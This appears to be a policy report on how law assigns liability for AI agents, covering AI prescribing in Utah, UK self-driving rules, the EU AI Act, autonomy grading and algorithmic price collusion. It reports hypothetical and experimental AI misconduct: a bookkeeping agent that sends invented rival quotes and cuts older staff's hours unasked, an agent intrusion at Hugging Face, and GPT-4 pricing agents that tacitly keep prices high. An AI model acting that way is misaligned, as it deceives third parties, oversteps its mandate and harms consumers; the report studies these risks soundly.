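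It is less certain how the system applies to general-purpose agents. Suppose the furniture workshop's owner asks one to invest $50,000 of spare cash, and it picks funds to suit his age and debts. That looks like personal advice, but the software company could argue that he pays it for bookkeeping, not advice. The company might also rely on the act's exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied in 1985 to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. That defence should fail because the agent tailored its choice to him.

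### Who should answer for the work?

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill relies on a licensed human. It would protect an AI developer from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and design specifications, explain the product's known failures, and keep these documents current. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The professional would remain liable for malpractice.

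This design keeps the whole licence with a person who has passed the exam, carries insurance and can lose the right to practise. It would not have helped Nippon, because Dela Torre used ChatGPT without going through a professional. It also assumes that the professional exercises judgement. A doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal is hardly using the tool, and it would be odd if adding the doctor's name protected the developer.

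The design works only if people catch the mistakes, and two controlled tests from 2025 suggest that they often don't. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al.) asked 20 practising doctors to review AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited.

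Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

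Both studies were small, and neither involved real patients. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may not get better at catching them, since people tend to be less attentive when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals and the reviewing doctor misses two-thirds of them. The review is still worthwhile because it prevents 33 errors, but 67 go out with a doctor's approval. The Utah figures can't show how many errors its reviewers missed, because nobody planted known errors to test them. The doctors also judged each case mostly on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot depend on access to the patient's existing health record, which would give a reviewer something to check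 the AI against. Regulators could also insert known errors into the queue, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scanners, and stop counting sign-off as a safeguard if reviewers miss too many.

Making the company the licence holder puts responsibility on the party that can correct a fault for every client at once and can carry the insurance. Illinois's ban on corporate legal practice reflects an old worry that a company will put profit before its clients. Financial regulation addresses this with a fiduciary duty and disclosure of conflicts, and law and medicine could adopt both. Utah's programme already partly treats the company as the licence holder, although the state insists that it does not license AI companies to practise a profession.

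In the third design, a regulator approves the system itself, as some regulators do with self-driving vehicles. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill has not passed. Eric Bressman, a doctor quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, wants common standards for deciding when clinical AI is ready to practise.

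Approval has the advantage of testing the software that does the work. But a developer may replace the approved version within months, so the regulator must either test again or agree in advance which changes need no new approval. The Healthy Technology Act also doesn't specify who pays or faces discipline when an approved system harms a patient. Approval is therefore better as an addition to a company licence than as a replacement for one.

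### Access to services

A drawback of strict licensing is that many people who cannot get a licensed professional get no help at all. Doctronic pointed out in its proposal that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient whose blood-pressure prescription runs out may stop taking the drug, which is probably more dangerous than letting software renew the prescription. OpenAI makes a similar argument about courts, calling ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice". There is certainly demand, since two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers.

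The usual reply is that people without access to a professional are also the least able to recognise bad advice. The Illinois Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 1841, saying that licensing protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that Utah's system can safely work independently, and wants a doctor to review each renewal when it is made.

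The access argument is fairly strong for routine renewals, where the drug is familiar, the task is narrow and delay does harm. Having a doctor review every renewal would bring back much of the delay. The argument is weak on the facts alleged in Nippon Life. Dela Torre already had a lawyer, who had given her an answer she didn't like, and the other side bore much of the cost of the filings that followed.

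## Naming a responsible company in advance: self-driving vehicles and the EU AI Act

A legislature can avoid the search for a responsible person by naming one before anything goes wrong. British law does this for self-driving vehicles by naming a company to answer for what a vehicle does on the road. The EU AI Act does something similar for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, giving companies duties over how they build and use a system, depending on what it is for. An AI agent that accepts any task is hard to fit into either scheme.

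### Authorising a vehicle in Britain

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test before the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise it. To pass, it must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately. The result depends on the place and conditions, so a car might pass on a dry motorway but fail in a crowded city centre.

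The authorisation covers particular features, such as a motorway-driving mode. It must specify how each feature switches on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the feature passes the test.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will probably be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job, and a public register records its name.

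Some self-driving features need a user-in-charge, a person in the driving seat who can take over. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user-in-charge must be awake, sober and licensed to drive, but doesn't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. Other features don't need a user-in-charge, so the vehicle can travel empty or with only passengers on board. A licensed operator must then oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. The same company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

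It is a crime to use a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it unless the vehicle has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A person has a defence if they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. Whoever puts a driverless vehicle on the road therefore risks prosecution unless a named company is responsible for it.

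### One red light

Suppose that in 2028 an authorised car drives itself through a red light in Leeds while a commuter in the driving seat reads the news on the car's screen. The regulator first has to decide whether the car committed a traffic infraction. It did if the self-driving feature was on and the car did something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control.

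The Act also requires the regulator to assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual". Driving through a red light, like speeding, is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, so the car committed an infraction. An offence that requires proof of intent would not count, because the assumption rules out that proof.

The commuter is immune from prosecution for the way the car drove. If prosecutors charge her, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the car had not already asked her to take over and given her enough time to do so. She remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car. The immunity would not have protected the backup driver in the Uber case. Her job was to watch the road, so the car was not travelling autonomously in the Act's sense.

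The regulator can then act against the self-driving entity. It might learn of the red light from the police, a camera or the company's own reports, and it can demand documents and interviews. It has three main sanctions:

- a compliance notice, which orders changes to make similar infractions less likely;
- a redress notice, which orders the company to put right or compensate for harm to road users; and
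- a monetary penalty, up to a maximum that ministers must set and may link to turnover.

It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. For most of these, it only needs to be satisfied that the car committed the infraction while the company was responsible for it. A redress notice also requires that the infraction caused road users loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. Nobody has to show that an engineer was careless. A compliance notice can also lead to a fix in every car that runs the same software, whereas a fine for a human driver affects only that driver.

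Small changes to the facts move the responsibility.

| What happened before the red light | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car gave no request to take over | The self-driving entity |
| The car asked the commuter to take over, and she ignored it until her time ran out | The commuter, unless the car failed to meet the rules for handling an unresponsive user safely |
| The commuter tampered with the car so that it would drive itself outside its authorised area | The commuter |
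| Nobody was in charge, and the operator's breach of its licensing duties was the whole cause | The operator |

These sanctions are civil, so the self-driving entity is not convicted of a crime for the red light. The criminal offences for companies mainly concern what they tell the regulator. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it had to provide, commits an offence unless it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years in prison if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The individual the company nominated as responsible for the information can also be guilty.

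If the car had hit a cyclist, an older law from 2018 would have covered compensation. Under that law, the insurer pays the victim promptly, so the cyclist doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash, such as the manufacturer.

### When the British rules take effect

This scheme does not protect commuters yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that it would receive the statement in 2027. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for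 full implementation, including authorisation.

The first major parts of the Act to take effect cover taxi-like and bus-like services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Companies had hoped to launch a fully autonomous passenger service in London in 2026, but no European city had one when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) was published that October. The government issues permits for these services, and in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

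The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of respondents to an earlier consultation supported this standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government replies that the standard is already higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It cites research by Waymo, a US robotaxi company, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The London Assembly Transport Committee is not convinced that results from American cities will carry over to London.

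### California's notices of noncompliance

California has a simpler procedure for a driverless car that breaks a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer of the driving technology when they see an apparent violation. As the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who has stopped the car leaves the notice with the registration papers inside or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.

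The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). A company can also lose its permit if it misses the filing deadline.

Wheelfront, a motoring website, stresses that these notices are not tickets and carry no fine. The lack of a fine may matter less than it seems, because a few hundred dollars would hardly trouble a company with a large fleet, but losing a permit would stop its business. Permits are also hard to earn. For light vehicles, manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each of two phases before they can offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A more serious weakness is that the department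 relies on the manufacturer to forward a complaint about itself.

In both Britain and California, a company has to identify itself to the regulator before its vehicles can drive themselves. The regulator therefore knows from its own records which company to contact, and doesn't have to ask what the software intended.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also assigns responsibility in advance, but according to a system's purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education, employment and the administration of justice.

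Under the AI Act, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets these requirements before selling it. An organisation or person that uses a system in its work is the deployer. In the furniture workshop example, the software company is the provider and the owner is the deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and watch for problems.

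These roles can change. If someone changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, they become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Under an amendment in the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that simplified the Act, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. It has none of these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

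The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU gave its final approval to the Omnibus on 29 June 2026.

### An agent with no fixed purpose

The AI Act's method works for software that screens job applications, because the provider knows what the software is for. A general agent receives its purpose from the user, one task at a time. Suppose the workshop is in the EU and its owner asks the bookkeeping agent to rank 40 applicants for a carpenter's job. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. If his request changes the agent's intended purpose, his ten-person workshop becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. If the software company clearly ruled out such uses, he also has no right to the company's help.

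It is doubtful whether a single typed request should count as changing a system's purpose. It is also unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category just by describing its product as something else. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 would make avoiding it harder. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if the same material shows that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

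Under that approach, a software company that advertised "an assistant for every office task" would probably be the provider of a high-risk system, even if its terms of service prohibited hiring. This seems better than placing the duties on the workshop, since only the software company can test or change the agent. However, it could turn almost every general agent into a high-risk system, and a provider that wanted to avoid this would have to sell a narrower product.

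The guidelines are less helpful if the agent changes the purpose itself. In the earlier example, the owner asked only for savings, and the agent cut the hours of his three oldest employees. AI that makes decisions about working conditions can fall under Annex III, but the software company sold a bookkeeping tool and the owner never asked for a staffing decision. The rule on changing a system's purpose is written for changes made by a person or company. A regulator could answer that such a decision was foreseeable once the agent had access to the shift schedule. That argument is fairly strong here, but weaker when an agent gains access on its own to a system nobody expected it to use.

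Gardhouse and colleagues identify further difficulties even for agents that clearly count as high-risk. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a provider can measure for a system that recognises images. Accuracy is much harder to measure for an agent that allocates housing assistance, because the agent may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer.

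An agent's performance can also vary greatly from one task to the next. In one example, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. Anthropic later improved the system, and it did much better in the company's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A test in one office would have been a poor guide to its performance in the other, even though the task was the same.

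The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models that don't depend on a declared use. A voluntary code of practice tells developers how to comply. Developers who follow it must assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test models in realistic set-ups, which can include agents with tools. These rules fit hacking like July's break-in at Hugging Face better than a list of high-risk uses does, because nobody sold the models involved for that purpose.

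The AI Act makes a provider responsible for the quality of its system, and a regulator can punish a provider that neglects its duties. But even if perfectly enforced, the Act would not generally treat a single bad decision as the provider's own infraction, as the British law does. An applicant whom the agent unfairly rejected would still need discrimination law to get compensation.

### Grading agents by autonomy

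In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2024), Smakman, Soder and colleagues propose adapting the British approach to AI agents. They would grade agents by autonomy and shift liability from users to developers as users lose control. A longer version with the same title, from the European think tank Interface (2025), grades an agent by how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can access, from a closed system to the whole web.

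| Level | The agent's freedom | Who mainly bears liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks under close supervision | The user |
| 3–4 | More of its own decisions, perhaps with approval steps | Increasingly the developer |
| 5 | Decides and acts with very little human involvement | The developer |

"Developer" here includes the lab that trains the model and the companies that build the agent around it. The boundary is not quite settled, because Interface also describes users as more clearly in charge at levels 1 to 3. Interface suggests strict liability might suit level 5.

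The scale is attractive mainly for its effect on design. If developers face more liability for a level 5 agent, they have a reason to add spending approvals and sell a level 3 or 4 agent instead. But users might choose the most autonomous agent available because someone else would be liable for its mistakes. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and supervising it where they can.

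In the workshop example, the owner set a goal, and the agent chose the method and could send emails without approval. That would put the agent at level 4 or 5 and move liability towards the lab and the software company. If the software company had required approval for each email, the same agent might have been at level 3. The level depends on settings that can change in a minute, so a court would need to know which settings applied when the email was sent. Interface acknowledges that measuring autonomy is an unsolved research problem.

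The scale also lacks the feature that makes the British law effective, which is that the Act names one responsible company before the journey begins. The scale instead helps a court divide liability among several companies after something has gone wrong. It doesn't create a legal wrong where none exists, so the timber supplier would still have to show that someone owed it a duty of care, whatever the agent's level.

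### How well the vehicle model transfers

An officer who sees a car run a red light can identify it by its number plate and trace the company through official records. The timber supplier sees an email from the workshop, with nothing to show that an agent wrote it or which companies were behind that agent.

A self-driving car also has one task, and legislators spent a century writing rules for it. Many of those rules depend only on what the vehicle did, so a regulator can apply them to an imaginary driver with no provable thoughts. Under the same test, the false quote would not count as an infraction. A person who sent that email would have committed fraud only if he knew the quote was false, and the test is applied as if nobody could prove what he knew. The test would work for a rule against displaying a wrong price or calling a number on a do-not-call list. To cover the false quote, legislators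 would first have to write a rule that did not depend on knowledge, such as one based on the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose.

Because a self-driving vehicle has one task, regulators can also set a standard for it. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people, and the draft safety principles cover behaviour such as controlling the vehicle and anticipating hazards. No examiner has a comparable test for whether a general assistant is careful and competent, since its tasks might range from negotiating with a supplier to rewriting a database.

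The third difference is the setting. An authorisation can limit a driving feature to motorways, and the car can hand control back to the driver before it leaves one, or come to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond. An agent with web access has no such boundary unless somebody builds one. It can also be harder to stop safely, because halting halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than finishing would. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over, but the owner of an agent that works overnight may not see its request until morning.

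The model transfers much better to an agent with a narrow job. Utah's prescription programme already resembles it, with a named company, a list of permitted drugs and a duty to pass difficult cases to a doctor. Regulators could extend the model to general agents by authorising individual features, as the British law does, rather than the whole system. They might authorise an agent's payment feature for purchases up to a fixed limit and name the company responsible for it, without approving everything else the agent can do. This would have dealt with the $5,000 varnish order but done little about the false quote, because the agent needed only email for that, and an email can be about anything.

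Such a scheme would also need an equivalent of the British offence of using a driverless vehicle without licensed oversight. Otherwise, only careful companies would register. The British offence is easy to detect because anyone can see an empty driving seat, but an unregistered agent that sends an email or fills in a form can look exactly like a person at a keyboard.

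## One agent acting for many users

Britain's vehicle law makes one company responsible for every car it puts forward for authorisation. An AI agent may work for a million people at once, but usually no law makes a company responsible for the combined effect of its work, and each user sees only their own tasks. If the bookkeeping agent invents rival quotes to bargain with suppliers for a thousand workshops, each supplier gets one odd email and each owner gets a welcome discount. Only the lab or the software company can notice the pattern. Sometimes no single transaction looks harmful. For example, a tenant who pays 2 per cent more rent than he would in a competitive market has no evidence that anything went wrong.

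### Ten incidents a week

Suppose one million users each give an agent one task a week, and one task in 100,000 causes $2,000 of harm. That makes 10 incidents and $20,000 of harm a week, or two cents per user. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, ten seconds of checking costs more than five cents. So it is sensible for a user never to check, since each user would average one incident about every 1,900 years. If the harm falls on a third party, the user has even less reason to take care.

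The developer, by contrast, can see about 520 incidents and $1.04 million of harm over a year. An automatic check that cost $200,000 a year and stopped half the incidents would prevent $520,000 of harm. But the developer can calculate this only if it receives reports of the incidents, and the fear of being sued may discourage it from collecting them. Few victims will sue to make the developer act, because a $2,000 loss seldom justifies hiring a lawyer.

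### Does a statistic count as knowledge?

The developer cannot tell which tasks will go wrong next week, but it can be almost sure that some will. If incidents occur independently at an average of ten a week, the chance of a week without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Under any rule that requires a guilty mind, the developer's liability may depend on whether the law treats this near-certainty as knowledge.

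It arguably does. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knowingly causes a result if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it, even if he doesn't know who the victim will be. Someone who poisons one bottle on a supermarket shelf knows that he will probably kill a shopper, but not which one. The civil rule on substantially certain injuries, which Ayres and Balkin rely on, could cover the developer in the same way.

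The objection is that nearly every large enterprise has this kind of knowledge. A railway company can predict that some people will die on its tracks next year, and nobody thinks it kills them knowingly. Knowledge would also depend on the number of customers. A company that offered the same agent to only 100 users would expect one incident in about 19 years, so it would lack the knowledge that its larger rival had. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts would therefore limit the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the victim is a particular person or someone in a small group in a localised area. The supermarket's customers might fit that description, but a million users and everyone their agents deal with would not.

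Some offences, such as fraud, also require knowledge of a fact about a particular act. A lab that expects ten invented quotes next week does not know that the timber supplier's email contains one.

Recklessness fits the figures better because it requires awareness of a risk rather than near-certainty of a result. The developer could reply that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is not "substantial". A prosecutor would answer that the relevant conduct was the decision to run the agent for a million people, which carried a risk of 520 incidents a year. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, since the developer made one decision about the whole service and none about individual tasks.

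The risk must also be unjustifiable, which requires much the same cost comparison as a design-defect case. Ignoring the $200,000 check would be hard to defend. But if the only remedy were to make users spend ten seconds checking every task, a developer could reasonably decide against it, because the checks would take about $2.9 million worth of users' time a year. Even if the risk was unjustifiable, prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company had read the figures, and few recklessness offences cover a purely financial loss of $2,000.

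So the statistics are good evidence of recklessness, but probably not of knowledge. They become more damaging if the incidents share a cause, because a developer that sees 400 deleted backups knows what to fix, whereas it would learn only that its agent is imperfect from 520 unrelated mishaps. In a negligence case, the victim could use the same figures to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and the court would not have to decide what the developer knew.

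### Why price-fixing law looks for an agreement

Price-fixing is the most developed area of law on harm that appears only when individual actions are taken together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not prohibit high prices. Suppose two timber merchants in the same town watch each other's price lists, and neither cuts its prices because each expects the other to match any cut. Both may charge more than they would in a competitive market without breaking the law. A court can order them not to make a deal, but it could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

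People who fix prices rarely write down their agreement, so courts usually infer it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) explains that claimants must show parallel conduct, such as similar price rises, and at least one "plus factor" that points to an agreement. The strongest plus factor is conduct that would have been against a company's own interest if it had acted alone.

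Competitors can also agree through a third party. If five merchants hire the same consultant, lawyers compare the consultant to the hub of a wheel and the merchants to its spokes. The merchants are in a conspiracy with one another only if they also share a common understanding, which lawyers call the rim.

### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters sued the company and about 50 large landlords, alleging that RealPage's clients gave it confidential data on rents and vacancies, which the software used to advise their competitors. They also alleged that the software was pricing more than four million homes by the end of 2022. In December 2023, a federal court in Tennessee let the main case proceed and dismissed a separate one about student housing.

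The court gave little weight to the renters' graphs of rising rents, since it was "hardly surprising" that rents rose between 2013 and 2023. It found the change in the landlords' strategy more convincing. Landlords had once cut rents to fill empty flats, but after adopting the software they prioritised higher rents over full buildings. According to the renters' analysis, vacancy rates explained 83 per cent of the variation in Atlanta rents from 2011 to 2016, but only 19.3 per cent from 2016 to 2022.

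The most persuasive evidence of a rim was that each landlord gave RealPage confidential data, knowing that RealPage required the same of its competitors. A landlord would gain nothing by giving this data to its competitors' adviser unless they did the same, so the shared tool could stand in for a meeting between them. In the same opinion, the court applied the rule of reason, which requires claimants to prove harm to competition, according to Clifford Chance (2024). The Justice Department had argued for the per se rule, which presumes that harm.

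The Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Under the terms described in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with limited exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved the deal.

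The landlord Greystar had already accepted a separate order, the *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina. It bars Greystar from agreeing with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product.

The renters' case ended in October 2026 with settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is about $90 for each of the four million homes before legal fees, so hardly any tenant would have sued alone. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had conspired. Several states are still suing and have told the North Carolina court that the federal deal does not resolve their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

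Before the judge approved the federal deal, the American Antitrust Institute asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the deal's terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules". The question is even more pressing for AI agents because a shared agent could apply the same rules for every client using only public prices. There would then be no pool of confidential data from which to infer a rim, meaning an agreement among the clients.

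### Pricing agents that never agreed

Economists have tested whether pricing programs can keep prices high when nobody shares data or makes a deal. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors set programs against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and gradually favours those that have worked best. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with several periods of low prices. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods of training, which would be impractical for most real businesses.

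Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them into the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The table applies the paper's demand formula to two sellers whose product costs $1 to make.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit per period | B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
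| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

Competition would lead both sellers to $1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge $1.93. If both charge $1.93, either can earn more for a while by cutting its price to $1.66, so the high price lasts only if each seller expects the other to retaliate.

In the experiment, each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The main runs used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. Fish and her co-authors tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods.

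Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One contained an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other contained a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first produced much higher prices, and total profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could type either sentence without thinking of collusion, so it would be hard to regulate what users tell their agents.

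The agents' notes help explain the prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

The August 2026 revision of the same paper repeats the experiment with the much more capable GPT-5.2 and finds that the results still hold. They also held when the researchers added noise, made demand for the two products unequal, or had the sellers use different pricing algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market for several goods, where the agents chose quantities and ended up dividing the market between them.

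All of this happened in simulations. The main experiment had only two sellers, no new competitor could enter, and the customers followed a formula. A real timber market has more sellers, and a merchant who lost customers might overrule the agent. The experiments are good evidence that high prices can arise without an agreement, but they cannot show how often this happens in real markets.

Nothing the agents did would clearly break section 1. They watched a competitor's prices and avoided provoking it, as human managers may lawfully do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is a fair warning to a company that has joined a conspiracy and blames its software, but section 1 still requires an agreement.

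### California's AB 325

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm". The definition, quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, covers any methodology "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to influence a price. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). An AI agent that sets prices for two timber merchants after reading their competitors' websites would probably qualify.

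The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. The larger change is that a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Federal courts generally require such facts, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). The Tennessee court, however, refused to require them from the renters before they had gathered evidence, so AB 325 guarantees Californians roughly the pleading standard that the renters had to argue for.

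Suppose the two merchants separately subscribe to the same agent, and it learns to keep timber prices high. Each has a contract with the software company, but they have no understanding with each other, so they probably haven't broken the law. That could change if the company advertised that it raised prices for every merchant in the county. Signing up would then look like accepting an invitation to join a scheme, which the Supreme Court treated as conspiracy in 1939. Coercion is unlikely if a merchant can override the price. If the merchants use agents from different developers, they may not share an algorithm, even though Fish and colleagues also found high prices between different algorithms.

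An earlier version of the bill went further, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It would have prohibited distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more people with the intent that it be used to set or recommend prices for similar products. That would have covered a specialist tool like RealPage's, even if its clients had no understanding with one another. But the developer of a general agent could still have replied that it had no particular use in mind. Requiring that developer to test the agent in simulated markets before offering it for pricing would be more useful, because the developer, unlike the merchants, can run those tests.

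### Dividing a loss among several agents

Agents can also together cause harm that none would cause alone. Suppose one merchant's agent always prices timber 2 per cent below a competitor's, and the competitor's agent always prices 5 per cent above the merchant's because its owner has better reviews. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they multiply the prices by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029, in every round of adjustments, so the prices double in about 25 rounds.

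Similar problems arise inside teams of agents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe cascades, in which one confused agent's error spreads to the agents that depend on it. They also warn against putting all the liability on the agent that hands out the work, because the providers of the other agents would then have no incentive to improve them. All the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to divide responsibility among developers. That problem would arise if a customer's agent hired agents from three other companies.

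Suppose agents from companies A, B and C cause a $100,000 loss, and A has gone bankrupt. A court that can measure each company's responsibility finds A 50 per cent responsible, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent.

| Rule | What the victim can collect | Who bears A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The full $100,000 from either B or C | B and C |
| Proportionate liability | $30,000 from B and $20,000 from C | The victim |
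| Market-share liability, if nobody can tell whose agent did it | From each solvent company, a part of the loss equal to its share of the market | Usually the victim |

Gabison and Xian explain that courts fall back on joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes. This protects the victim, who could hardly work out what passed between the agents. It can be harsh on C, which may pay five times its share and recover little from the others. Companies can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance how to split a loss, and by refusing to connect their agents to those of a company that could not pay. US antitrust law is harsher still, because each conspirator is liable for three times the whole loss and, since a 1981 Supreme Court decision, has had no federal right to make the others contribute.

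These rules only divide liability that already exists. In the timber price example, a customer would first have to show that a merchant or developer did something wrong, perhaps by leaving out a price ceiling.

Market-share liability comes from a 1980 California case, Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer or other conditions years later and could not find out which company had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Many other states have rejected the rule or limited it to similar drugs.

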